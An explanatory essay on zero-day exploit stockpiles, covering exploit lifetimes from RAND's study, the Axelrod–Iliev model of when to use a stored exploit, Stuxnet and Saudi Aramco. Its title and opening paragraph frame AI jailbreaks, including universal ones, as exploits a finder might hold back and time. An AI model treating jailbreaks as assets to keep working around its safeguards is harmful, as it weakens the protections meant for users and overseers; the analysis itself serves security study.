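# Zero-day stockpiles: how attackers manage exploit lifetimes, and what this suggests about AI jailbreaks

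## Software flaws, exploits and why anyone stores them

A zero-day stockpile is a set of exploits, or working attacks, for software flaws that the software's maker does not know about, kept secret for later use. Intelligence services, police suppliers, brokers and criminal groups keep such stockpiles. The practice is controversial because everyone else who runs the software stays exposed for as long as the secret lasts. The holder also takes a risk, since an exploit that works today may fail next year. A jailbreak is any method that gets an AI model to do work its safeguards are meant to block, and people who find one may face a similar choice between using it and holding it back. A universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. Whether the experience of software stockpiles carries over to jailbreaks depends on how people find, keep and lose exploits.

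### Vulnerabilities, exploits and chains

All large programs contain mistakes, or bugs. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Many bugs only crash a program or garble its output. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not allow, and an exploit is the working code or procedure that takes advantage of it.

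A hypothetical messaging app called Heron draws a small preview of every picture it receives. Its programmers forgot one check on incoming picture files, so a malformed picture can make the app run instructions hidden inside it. The missing check is the vulnerability, and a picture built to trigger it reliably on real phones is the exploit. While Heron's maker is unaware of the flaw, both the flaw and the picture are zero-days, named for the number of days the maker has known. If the maker learns of the flaw and releases a corrected version in March, the flaw becomes an n-day: it is public and a patch is available, but it remains open on every phone whose owner has not installed the March version. Attackers can keep using it against those phones, but they need a zero-day to reach people who install every update on the day it appears. This is the main reason zero-days are worth storing.

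An attacker often needs more than one exploit. The phone keeps Heron in a closed compartment, so the malicious picture gives access only to Heron's messages. An attacker who wants the microphone needs a second exploit to break out of the compartment, and perhaps a third to gain an administrator's rights. Together these form an exploit chain, in which every link must work in turn. Fixing the flaw behind any link stops the whole attack, so Ablon and Bogart count an exploit as dead once a single vulnerability it relies on becomes known. The holder still has the other links and can look for a replacement for the broken one.

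Published counts of zero-days depend on the definition used. Google counts vulnerabilities that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). This definition excludes exploits that people hold but have not used. Google's annual figures therefore cover only the zero-days that attackers used and defenders noticed, which may be a small or a large part of what people hold.

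### The life of a vulnerability

Programmers introduce vulnerabilities into code, usually by accident, and these can go unnoticed for years. Someone who finds one privately and wants to use or sell it normally starts with a proof of concept, which shows that an attack works in one case. Turning this into a dependable exploit means testing it against the many versions and settings that real targets run. Some flaws never become dependable exploits, and others become exploitable only later. Ablon and Bogart describe one that was useless in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out. It then lasted more than five years before a patch fixed it.

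While one party keeps a flaw secret, another may find it too, which is called rediscovery or collision. If the second finder also keeps it secret, each holder believes they are the only one. If the second finder reports it to the maker, the first holder's exploit will stop working once the flaw is patched. Researchers can observe only the collisions that end in publication. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two secret stockpiles but had to compare one with public records, so nobody outside the organisations that hold such stockpiles knows how much those of rival states overlap.

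Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, someone who finds a flaw reports it to the maker and allows a fixed period, commonly 90 days, for a fix before the details become public. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and several academic institutions, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes reports to makers and allows them 120 days. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release, among the cases that makers fixed, was between 96 and 119 days. Someone secretly holding a flaw therefore tends to have about three more months to use it after another person reports it, without knowing that a fix is coming. Others may also find or exploit the flaw before the details are published. In October 2026, as Lbath and colleagues record, three parties reported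 the same flaw in the web programming language PHP within six weeks of one another, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in companies, a patch for the software on employees' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. They also cite a measurement of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, in which half had the fix after 27 days where updates installed silently, and after 41 days where owners had to act. The exploit becomes less useful over those weeks and months, first against the careful targets for whom the holder wanted a zero-day.

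Real cases do not always follow this order. Some flaws will never be patched because the maker has abandoned the product, and Ablon and Bogart call these immortal. Sometimes a developer describes a bug on a public mailing list without realising that it matters for security, and no patch follows. A flaw can also be patched in one product but remain in another. In one case in the RAND data, Microsoft had patched a flaw in its own software, but a copy of the same code in another company's product was still exploitable, and the flaw there was not publicly known.

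### How a holder loses an exploit

Stockpilers and their critics argue most about losing an exploit to rediscovery, because an adversary might then have it too. A holder can also lose an exploit in other ways. If the holder uses it, a defender may detect the attack, work out how it was done and alert the software's maker, which people in the trade call burning the exploit. The maker may also remove the flaw unknowingly while rewriting that part of the program for reasons unrelated to security. Older versions remain vulnerable, and Ablon and Bogart call exploits that work only on those versions zombies. An insider may also leak the stockpile, or an intruder may steal it. A hacker using the name Phineas Fisher used his own zero-day to break into Hacking Team, a company that sold exploits to governments, and took its data and source code.

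Little is known about how often each of these happens. The vulnerability researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed said they lost most of their exploits to code changes and fewer to rediscovery. None believed they had ever lost one because a customer used it or because it leaked. But sellers rarely learn whether or when a customer uses an exploit, so their impression is weak evidence that use is safe. Their view that code changes end most exploits also fits poorly with the study's own data. Of the 207 exploits in the study, 69 ended with a security patch after an outside party found the flaw, while code revisions removed 21. The interviewees may count routine patches as code changes, or their own stockpiles may have fared differently.

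Holders have a reason to wait before using an exploit, because it can be burned only by being used. They also have reasons to hurry, because rediscovery, rewrites and theft can affect even an unused exploit.

### Who keeps exploits

Intelligence services and armed forces want access to particular targets, often well-defended ones, and want that access to stay secret. They cannot always predict which targets will matter, so they have reason to store exploits they don't need immediately. They may also keep exploits to test their own defences.

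Police forces mostly want to get into a suspect's device, and many buy the tools to do so. Their suppliers include commercial surveillance vendors, which develop exploits and sell them to governments. A vendor needs its product to keep working for all its clients, so a spare exploit is valuable as a replacement when one fails. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 the year before, and could attribute 42 of them. The Record reports that Google attributed 18 of those, definitely or probably, to surveillance vendors and 15 to state espionage groups. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) counts only firm attributions and gives 15 for vendors and 12 for state groups. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that 2025 was the first year since Google began tracking in which more zero-days were attributed to vendors than to state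 groups. These figures cover only detected use, so a service that stockpiles exploits but rarely uses them would barely appear in them.

Brokers act as intermediaries between finders and buyers and want a margin on each sale. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties. Reselling earns the broker more, but each additional holder makes detection or theft more likely and leaves the team with less control over what happens to its exploits. Developers with good connections prefer to sell directly to buyers.

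Criminal groups use or trade exploits to make money. Zero-days are useful to them but often unnecessary, because many machines remain unpatched against publicly known vulnerabilities. Many attacks, perhaps most, rely on these known vulnerabilities.

Security researchers work on both sides. Those who work for bug bounties, the rewards software makers offer for reports, want payment or credit and hold a flaw only until the maker has dealt with it. Google's Project Zero builds full exploits to judge how serious a flaw is, but gives its findings to makers within 90 days. Other researchers sell to governments, and some people have done both kinds of work during their careers. Estimates of the number of top-tier researchers vary widely. One expert told Ablon and Bogart that about 300 serve the United States and probably 1,500 exist worldwide, while another person put the number working for US defence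 contractors alone at 3,000.

### What the holder weighs

Anyone deciding whether to buy, keep or use an exploit has to estimate its expected lifetime, its cost and the future value of its target.

An exploit's expected lifetime is how long it will probably keep working, which determines how far ahead its holder can plan. It differs from the age of the flaw, which may have been in the code for a decade before anyone found it.

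The cost of developing or buying an exploit starts with the time it takes to find a usable flaw and turn it into a reliable exploit. Ablon and Bogart add the price of the device or software under study, the test laboratory, the researchers' salaries and the work of adapting the exploit each time the maker releases a new version. Scarcity can push the purchase price far above the cost of the labour. Once the holder has paid, the decision to use the exploit depends on the cost of replacing it. A holder with several other ways into the same system can risk having one discovered.

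The future value of the target is the hardest to judge. In the Heron example, the phone's owner may be a junior diplomat today and lead a negotiation in two years, when her messages would be worth far more. But by then she may have switched apps, or the negotiation may never take place. An exploit for widely used software has an advantage because it is likely to work on some target that the holder cannot yet name.

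Waiting to use an exploit makes sense when the likely gain in the target's value outweighs the chance of losing the exploit in the meantime. A formal model can turn this comparison into a rule for when to use the exploit. The model requires a numerical chance of loss, which different writers express in different units.

### Half-life, life expectancy and yearly loss

The yearly loss rate is the share of working exploits that stop working within a year. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a set of exploits to stop working. Life expectancy is the average time an exploit lasts. When the loss rate is constant, life expectancy is longer than the half-life because a few long-lived exploits raise the average.

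With a constant loss rate, any one of these figures gives the other two. Write *q* for the share lost each year. After *t* years the surviving share is (1 − *q*)^*t*, and the conversions are:

- life expectancy = 1 ÷ [−ln(1 − *q*)]
- half-life = 0.693 × life expectancy
- yearly loss = 1 − 2^(−1 ÷ half-life), with the half-life in years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 0.693 is ln 2. A holder who starts with 100 exploits and loses 10% a year has 90 after one year, 81 after two, and 50 after about six and a half.

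| Yearly loss | Half-life | Life expectancy | Still working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 19.5 years | 77% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 9.5 years | 59% |
| 13.5% | 4.8 years | 6.9 years | 48% |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 3.5 years | 24% |
| 50% | 1 year | 1.4 years | 3% |
| 90% | 3.6 months | 5.2 months | less than 0.01% |

The 13.5% row corresponds to the life expectancy of 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart report. They had to assume a constant rate to calculate it because many of their exploits still worked when the study ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Without that assumption, they estimated a median of 5.07 years, fairly close to the 4.8 in the table.

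These formulas don't work for every yearly percentage. They would convert the same study's widely cited rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year into a life expectancy of 17 years rather than 6.9. The 5.7% is the median share of a changing stockpile that became public over one-year windows, in a sample that included immortal and rewritten flaws. The 6.9 years come from a smaller sample without those flaws.

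A constant rate also implies that an exploit that has survived five years is as likely to survive the next year as one found yesterday. This assumption fails when losses come in bursts, for instance when a maker replaces a whole component on a known date. The calculation also changes for a chain, which fails if any of its links does. If each of three links independently has a 10% chance of failing in a year, the chain survives the year with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Its half-life is 2.2 years, a third of that of a single link.

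## When to use a stored exploit: the Axelrod–Iliev model and Stuxnet

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a mathematical model for deciding whether to use an exploit now or save it for later. Axelrod and Iliev adapted it from a model of surprise that Axelrod had published in 1979. They compare an exploit to a double agent, whom a spy service can use to mislead its enemy. Saving the agent for an important moment may be worthwhile, but the enemy may discover him before then.

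### The model

The model divides time into periods, for example years. In each period the holder sees the current stakes, *s*, meaning what a use of the exploit would be worth now, and decides whether to use it or wait. The holder does not know the future stakes, which the model draws at random, but does know how likely each level is. Three other numbers matter:

- *P*, the persistence, is the probability that the exploit still works in the next period if the holder does not use it now.
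- *S*, the stealth, is the same probability if the holder does use it now. It is normally lower, because use can burn the exploit.
- *w*, the discount factor, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today. With *w* = 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents now.

The holder chooses a threshold, *T*, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least *T*. With a low threshold, the holder uses the exploit often, for smaller average gains and with more chances of losing it, while a high threshold saves it for high stakes that may not arise before it stops working.

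Let *V* be the value of a working exploit before the holder sees the period's stakes, and *G(T)* the average gain when the holder uses it. The stakes reach the threshold with probability Pr(*s* ≥ *T*). The holder then gains *G(T)* and has a probability *S* of still having a working exploit next period, which makes this outcome worth *G(T)* + *wSV*. If the stakes fall short, the holder waits and has only the discounted chance of a working exploit next period, worth *wPV*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives:

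*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G(T)* + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

*V* appears on both sides because a holder whose exploit survives faces the same problem again. Moving every term with *V* to the left and dividing gives:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *G(T)* / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) · *w*(*P* − *S*)]

The numerator is the average gain per period while the exploit works. In the denominator, 1 − *wP* is the share of value lost each period even if the exploit is unused, and the remaining term is the extra loss from using it.

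Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. In the Heron example, a roll of 1 might stand for a year in which the diplomat's messages are dull, and a 6 for the year in which she leads the negotiation. With *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, an unused exploit has a yearly loss of 20% and a half-life of about three years. If the holder acts on a 3 or more, the chance of use is 2/3 and the average gain is 4.5, so the numerator is their product, 3. The denominator is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, which gives a value of 5.77. If the holder waits for a 4 or more, the value falls to 2.5 ÷ 0.46 = 5.43.

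| Use the exploit on a roll of | Chance of use each year | Average gain per use | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 or more | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 or more | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 or more | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 or more | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 only | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is therefore to use the exploit on a roll of 3 or more, though using it on a 2 as well loses almost no value. In any single year, using the exploit is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so using it is better when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. Here that break-even point is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or 2.08, so a roll of 2 falls just short. A holder who waits for a 6 loses much more, about half the exploit's value.

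### What makes waiting worthwhile

The break-even point is the future value that the holder puts at risk by acting now. It rises with persistence (*P*), because a more persistent exploit, if left unused, is more likely to still work when a better occasion comes. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best threshold for different levels of persistence, with stealth set at half of persistence. The best threshold is 1 when *P* is 0.4 or less, 3 when *P* is 0.8 or 0.9, and 4 when an unused exploit never fails.

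Unlike persistence, stealth favors using an exploit sooner, though both qualities make it more valuable. With *P* fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 2 once *S* reaches 0.5, and to 1 once *S* reaches 0.7, because a holder who can probably use the exploit again has little reason to save it.

Rare, very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the other numbers stay the same, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or more. A more extreme die might have five faces worth 1 and one worth 100, which roughly matches the situation of a state that expects quiet years and an occasional war. The best policy is then to wait for the 100, which gives the exploit a value of 49, against 27 for using it every year. But half of the holders who follow this policy would lose their exploits without ever using them, so an expired, unused exploit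 does not show that its holder misjudged. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders that the attacks they see in calm times are a poor guide to their exposure, because an attacker may be saving better exploits for a crisis.

By contrast, a criminal who sells stolen credit card data earns about the same amount whenever the theft takes place, so waiting only delays the gain and risks losing the exploit. If every use is worth the same amount *g*, using the exploit in every period gives it a value of *g* ÷ (1 − *wS*). The gain *g* is then above the break-even point if *wP* is less than 1, which is true as long as the criminal discounts the future at all. The best policy is to use the exploit at once and for as long as it works, however persistent or easy to detect it is. Axelrod and Iliev think the same may apply to terrorists who simply want to cause harm.

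Someone holding a real exploit would have to estimate *P* and *S*. For stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that zero-day attacks last 312 days on average. At a constant rate of loss, this gives an exploit in use about a 31% chance of lasting a year. For persistence, they note that over three years other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox, and conclude that *P* would be close to 1. This is too optimistic, since rediscovery is only one way to lose an unused exploit. RAND's later estimate of a 6.9-year life expectancy corresponds to a *P* of about 0.87. *P* and *S* also depend on the target. The same exploit is more persistent against a company that installs patches late, and stealthier against one that rarely checks its networks.

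### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Axelrod and Iliev write that it temporarily disabled 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges and probably delayed enrichment by about six months. They judge that it had low persistence, because it relied on four zero-days, and good stealth, because it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were very high, since a delay was worth most before Iran could build a nuclear weapon. All three factors favour immediate use, which they say is apparently what happened.

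However, the four zero-days and the 17 months belong to different versions of Stuxnet. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, analyses a version already circulating in November 2007. That version spread through project files for Siemens industrial software and exploited no Microsoft flaws. The zero-days came with later versions. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) dates the first use of one of them, a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, to March 2010. A Belarusian antivirus company reported the worm on 17 June 2010.

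| Version | First known in circulation | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known version, no Microsoft flaws | November 2007 | 31 months |
| First version with Microsoft zero-days | June 2009 | 12 months |
| First version with all four | March 2010 | 3 months |

The version that best fits the description of low persistence was therefore also the one that defenders caught soonest. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), an industrial security specialist who analysed both the worm and the plant, argues that the added exploits made the worm much easier to recognise as malicious. The 2007 version could pass for an ordinary, perhaps pirated, engineering project. If he is right, adding zero-days to an attack can reduce its stealth as well as its persistence.

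Persistence may not have been low, either. By November 2008 other malware was using the shortcut flaw, and in April 2009 a security magazine published details of another of the four, a flaw in Windows printing. According to Symantec's timeline, Microsoft patched them only in August and September 2010, after the discovery of Stuxnet. The shortcut flaw therefore stayed open for more than 20 months after other malware began using it. The attackers may still have expected a patch much sooner, and one lucky outcome is weak evidence of the odds they faced. The June 2009 version of Stuxnet used the printing flaw two months after the magazine described it. Its makers may have been hurrying to use an exploit they were about to lose, or they may have learned of the flaw from the magazine.

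Symantec's records show that the attackers released each version quickly. The median time between building a version and infecting the first machine at a chosen target was 26 days, and the shortest was 12 hours. This fits a policy of immediate use, but it does not show how long the attackers had held the exploits before putting them into the worm.

Langner's account also gives reason to doubt that stealth is a fixed property of an exploit. He argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but chose to wear them out slowly so that Iranian engineers would not suspect sabotage. They accepted a smaller gain from each use in return for a better chance of continuing the attack. In the model, stealth is a given number, and the holder cannot increase it by doing less damage.

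Langner thinks the attackers had become less worried about discovery by 2009. He speculates that exposure may even have helped them by showing other countries what a digital weapon could do. In the model, the only effect of discovery is that the holder loses the exploit. A state that wants its rivals to know what it can do might act earlier than the formula recommends, and with less care.

The model also lets the holder decide again in every period whether to use the exploit. The 2007 version of Stuxnet was built to stop spreading after 4 July 2009, but Langner found that the attackers had no technical means of switching it off on controllers it had already infected. In an attack of this kind, using the exploit once commits the attacker to a series of later uses, some of them perhaps at a bad moment.

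Analysts also disagree about the side effects. Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Axelrod and Iliev treat this spread as an accident and think the attackers probably underestimated its consequences. The spread weakened the norm against industrial sabotage, but it also alerted the operators of power grids and other infrastructure to a real danger. Langner instead thinks the attackers expected the worm to spread and accepted this, because it travelled with contractors who worked at several sites and it reported the machines it infected back to its makers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, since Langner estimates a delay of two years and Axelrod and Iliev estimate six months.

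### Saudi Aramco and the problem of hindsight

Soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, an attack that Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran hit 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. It did not reach the systems that control oil production, which were on separate networks. The company noticed the attack promptly and cleaned up within four days, and errors in the program suggested that its makers had hurried. Stealth was therefore low, which normally favours waiting. Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing by the stakes, since Iran presumably felt it had to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. In their model, immediate use is the best choice when the stakes are high enough.

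This explanation is hard to disprove, because the main evidence that Iran saw the stakes as high is that it attacked. If Iran had waited, one could have said that the stakes were not yet high enough. Stuxnet is also a weak test, because Axelrod and Iliev judged that persistence, stealth and stakes all favoured immediate use, so it cannot be used to check whether the formula weighs them correctly against one another. They judged all their cases after the event and give no numbers for any of them.

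Their two other cases have a similar weakness. Chinese cyber espionage against American companies went on for years at moderate stakes, even though the targets often discovered it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its exploits to expire soon or some targets not to notice. Either explanation would fit the model. The last case does not involve software. In September 2010, during a dispute over a fishing captain held by Japan, China cut off exports of rare earths, minerals used in electronics. It supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources. China's hold over the market would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it, and China could hardly use it twice. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too early.

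When an actor behaves as the model recommends, Axelrod and Iliev count this as support for the model, and when it doesn't, they conclude that the actor made a mistake. That is a reasonable way to use a model that gives advice, but it provides little evidence that real attackers follow the rule. A fairer test would estimate *P* and *S* for many exploits before looking at when their holders used them, then check whether the more persistent ones stayed unused for longer. Only the holders have the records needed to do this.

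### A growing market for exploits

Axelrod and Iliev also asked what would happen as more people searched for vulnerabilities to sell. They expected vulnerabilities to be rediscovered more often, which would lower persistence. Holders would then set lower thresholds and use their exploits sooner. Prices would fall because supply would grow and each exploit would be worth less to its owner. They did not expect the supply to run out. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers had found more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome, and new versions keep introducing others.

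Their argument depends on how much rediscovery increases. A very large supply of flaws makes it less likely that two searchers find the same one, and the browser figures they use elsewhere suggest that this was rare. In their table, moderate changes in persistence also have modest effects. When *P* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, with stealth at half of *P*, the exploit's value drops by about 12%, from 6.52 to 5.77. The break-even stakes fall from 2.6 to 2.1, so the holder of the die still acts on a 3 or more. They also base their price forecast only on supply and quality. If more governments want to buy, prices can rise even as each exploit becomes less durable.

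### Paulson and Griffin's alternative

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin called the model an excellent start but thought it impractical, mainly because nobody can measure the stakes. They argued that decision-makers in a polarised political environment treat every situation as high-stakes, and that a threshold nobody can measure gives them little guidance. They also objected that the model treats current stakes as independent of earlier ones, whereas each crisis usually grows out of the last. Axelrod and Iliev had acknowledged this, and suggested that linked stakes would matter most over very short intervals.

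Another objection is that Axelrod and Iliev's formula has no separate term for what happens after discovery. When Germany discovered that the United States had allegedly tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, there was diplomatic damage as well as the loss of access. Axelrod and Iliev do mention subtracting such losses from the expected gain, but Paulson and Griffin feared that a model without a separate term for them would encourage states to attack early and often.

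Their own model looks for the best date of first use, *τ*. It replaces the stakes with a gain *G(t)* and a loss *L(t)*, a negative number, that can change over time:

*V(τ)* = (*Pw*)^*τ* · *G(τ)* + Σ *w*^*t* · {E[*G(t)*] · *S*^(*t* − *τ*) + E[*L(t)*] · (1 − *S*^(*t* − *τ*))}

The sum runs over all periods after *τ*, and E means the expected value. In each later period, the attacker receives the gain if the attack is still undetected and suffers the loss if it has been detected. When gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, Paulson and Griffin show that the best choice is to attack at once if the total is positive and never to attack otherwise. Axelrod and Iliev also advise attacking at once when stakes are constant, but their model doesn't include the option of never attacking.

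To model less predictable situations, Paulson and Griffin let the gain move up or down at random by a fixed step in each period. They simulated this 10,000 times over ten periods and recorded the best date to attack in each run. With small steps this was usually the last date, and with steps ten times larger it was usually close to the start. But they picked each date after seeing the whole run, which no real holder can do, so the results don't give a holder a rule for when to attack.

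The formula also appears to be flawed, because persistence reduces only the gain at the moment of first use. All later gains and losses count in full, even though an exploit that fails before its first use can produce neither. This probably explains an odd result in their simulations of Chinese espionage. Lowering *P* from 0.8 to 0.2 increased the share of runs in which the latest possible date was best from 24% to 35%, although one would expect a shorter-lived exploit to be used sooner.

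Paulson and Griffin also kept *P* and *S*, which they admitted are difficult to measure, and chose the values for each case themselves. For Stuxnet they set *P* at 0.2, *S* at 0.8, the initial gain at 5 and the loss at −2. With these values, immediate use was always best if the gain changed slowly, but it was best in only about 35% of runs if the gain changed in large steps. For Aramco they worked backwards from the attack. Immediate use required an initial gain above 5.7 in one version of the model and above 11.3 in another, so they inferred that Iran must have expected a large gain. They added that Iran might instead have been very unsure about future gains. Uncertainty therefore favours delay in the Stuxnet case and immediate use in the Aramco case, which makes it easy to fit the model to almost any attack date.

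### Two rivals with stockpiles

Both models have only one decision-maker, and the target never strikes back. In a two-player game published in 2020, each player divides a budget between defending its own systems and producing zero-days, then decides how many zero-days to use and how many to store. In the simplest version, the chance of a successful defence is the defender's effort divided by the combined effort of both players. Each player's overall benefit is the product of three terms, one each for its stockpile, its defence and its attack.

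When the two rivals are identical and value the three terms equally, and defence costs as much as producing zero-days, each puts half its budget into the stockpile, a quarter into attacks and a quarter into defence. The stockpile's share is large mainly because of how the game defines benefit. Stored exploits count directly, while the results of attack and defence depend on what the rival does. Because the three terms multiply, a player with no stockpile gets no benefit, however well it attacks and defends.

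A less obvious result is that if defence becomes more expensive for one player, that player defends less and both players attack less. The rival needs less force against a weaker defence, and the player with the higher costs has less to spend on attacks. The paper that presents the game suggests that expensive defence might therefore calm a conflict, but leaves this as a question for further work.

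The game covers a single period, so it cannot show when a player should use a stored exploit, and it does not model persistence or stealth. It also assumes that the zero-days a player develops work only against its rival, but rivals often run the same software.

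## How long exploits last: RAND's study of 200 zero-days

Axelrod and Iliev had to estimate persistence from browser bugs, because nobody who held exploits had let researchers count them. For their RAND study, Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private research group, which they call BUSBY to keep it anonymous. The Intercept (2017) pointed out that earlier studies had used artificial data or flaws submitted to bug bounty programmes. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat its collection as a stand-in for what a technically advanced state might hold.

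### BUSBY's records

The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. They leave out another 20 to 30 from the later years that were too sensitive to include because of current operations. Three analysts spent a week searching the code and its documentation for three dates in the life of each exploit. An exploit's birth is the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, its maturity is the day the exploit first worked reliably, and its death is the day an outsider made the flaw public.

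To find out whether a flaw was public, the analysts searched online for function names and other text specific to it, and checked mailing lists and databases of known vulnerabilities. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. If anyone had described it in public, even as an ordinary bug, they counted it as dead. Trying the exploit on the latest version of the product would have been a better test, but in most cases they did not have permission. Some flaws they counted as living may therefore have already been fixed, since makers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

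| Status in March 2016 | Exploits | Included in the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Living: not public, product still maintained | 66 | Yes |
| Ended by a security patch | 69 | Yes |
| Described in public without a security notice | 6 | Yes |
| Removed when the maker rewrote the code | 21 | No |
| Immortal: product abandoned | 13 | No |
| Disclosed by BUSBY itself | 8 | No |
| Uncertain | 24 | No |

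BUSBY disclosed some of the flaws it held for teaching or marketing, and others because it expected someone else to find them soon. Of the 141 exploits in the included groups, the lifetime estimate uses only the 127 with a known birth date.

### From dates to a life expectancy

By the end of the study, outsiders had found 63 of the 127 flaws. An average of those 63 lifetimes would be too low, because the longest-lived exploits are the most likely to still be alive when a study ends. Ablon and Bogart therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It takes the exploits still under observation in each stretch of time, calculates the share that survive it, and multiplies the shares together.

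A simplified version with yearly steps shows how this works. In the first year after birth, 26 of the 127 exploits died. Another 5 were still alive but less than a year old when the study ended, so they count for only part of the year. The share surviving the first year is about 0.791. Of the 96 exploits the analysts could follow into a second year, 10 died, and the share surviving that year is about 0.892. The chance of surviving both years is 0.791 × 0.892, or 71%. Continuing in this way, Ablon and Bogart found that a quarter of exploits die within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years and three quarters within 9.53 years.

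Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life expectancy of 6.9 years by assuming a constant loss rate. Under that assumption, the average is the exploits' total time under observation divided by the number of deaths. With 63 deaths, that implies about 435 years of observation. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 5.39 to 8.84 years. In their summary, they wrongly describe this as the range in which any given exploit is likely to die. At a constant loss rate, only about 18% of exploits would die between those ages.

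A constant loss rate, here 13.5% a year, also implies a particular distribution of lifetimes, which we can compare with the observed lifetimes.

| | Observed | Constant loss, mean of 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter dead by | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |
| Half dead by | 5.1 years | 4.8 years |
| Three quarters dead by | 9.5 years | 9.6 years |
| Alive after 1 year | 79% | 87% |
| Alive after 5 years | 50% | 48% |
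| Alive after 10 years | 20% | 23% |

The two columns agree well except in the first year, when exploits died faster than the constant rate predicts. The observed loss was 21% in that year and then averaged about 11% a year until the fifth. A new exploit was therefore about twice as likely to die in the coming year as one that had lasted a year. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that their model overestimates survival in the first two years but consider the risk constant enough for an average. A plausible explanation for the early losses is that some flaws are easier to find and so disappear first.

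The agreement at the upper end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure of 9.53 years is the age at which a single exploit died. Only three exploits were still under observation nine years after birth, and that one death lowered estimated survival from 33% to 20%.

The choice of which exploits to count also affects the estimate of life expectancy. The sensitive exploits missing from the records were probably still working, since they mattered to current operations. If 25 such exploits had each survived for two years, including them would raise life expectancy to about 7.7 years. Leaving out flaws in rewritten code raises the estimate, because a rewrite also ends an exploit against targets that install every update. If BUSBY had held the 21 flaws in rewritten code for as long as the average exploit in the sample, about 3.4 years, counting them as losses would lower life expectancy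 to about 6 years and raise the yearly loss to about 15%. Both adjustments are rough, but with either one, exploits of this kind still typically last for years.

### Traits that did not predict lifetime

Holders want to know which exploits will last, but Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant difference in life expectancy by type of flaw, platform, whether the program's source code was public, or the kind of access the exploit required. Exploits for open-source programs had a life expectancy of 6.5 years, and those for closed-source programs 6.9. The averages for Linux and Windows were further apart, at 8.6 and 6.4 years, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

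Exploits that work remotely, or that need the victim to do something such as open a file, lasted a little over five years, while exploits for attackers who already have some access to the machine lasted 7.6 years. This was the most suggestive difference Ablon and Bogart found. When they pooled the first two kinds and compared them with all the rest, the p-value was 0.068, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They chose this grouping after looking at the curves, which makes the evidence weaker still.

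The study recorded 63 deaths spread over as many as eight categories, so it could have missed quite large differences in how long different kinds of exploit last. How long an exploit took to build also had no visible effect on its lifetime. A former manager of exploit developers thought the best sign that an exploit would last was that others had already searched thoroughly for flaws of the same kind. Other researchers agreed with him, but BUSBY's records contain no data to test this. Ablon and Bogart advise holders to work on whichever flaws are easiest to find or most effective.

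### Why the yearly loss is not 5.7%

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017), a set of slides for a panel at the Black Hat security conference, lists the study's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year next to its life expectancy of 6.9 years, as if both described the same thing. A holder who plans on losing only 5.7% of their exploits a year will end up with fewer than they need.

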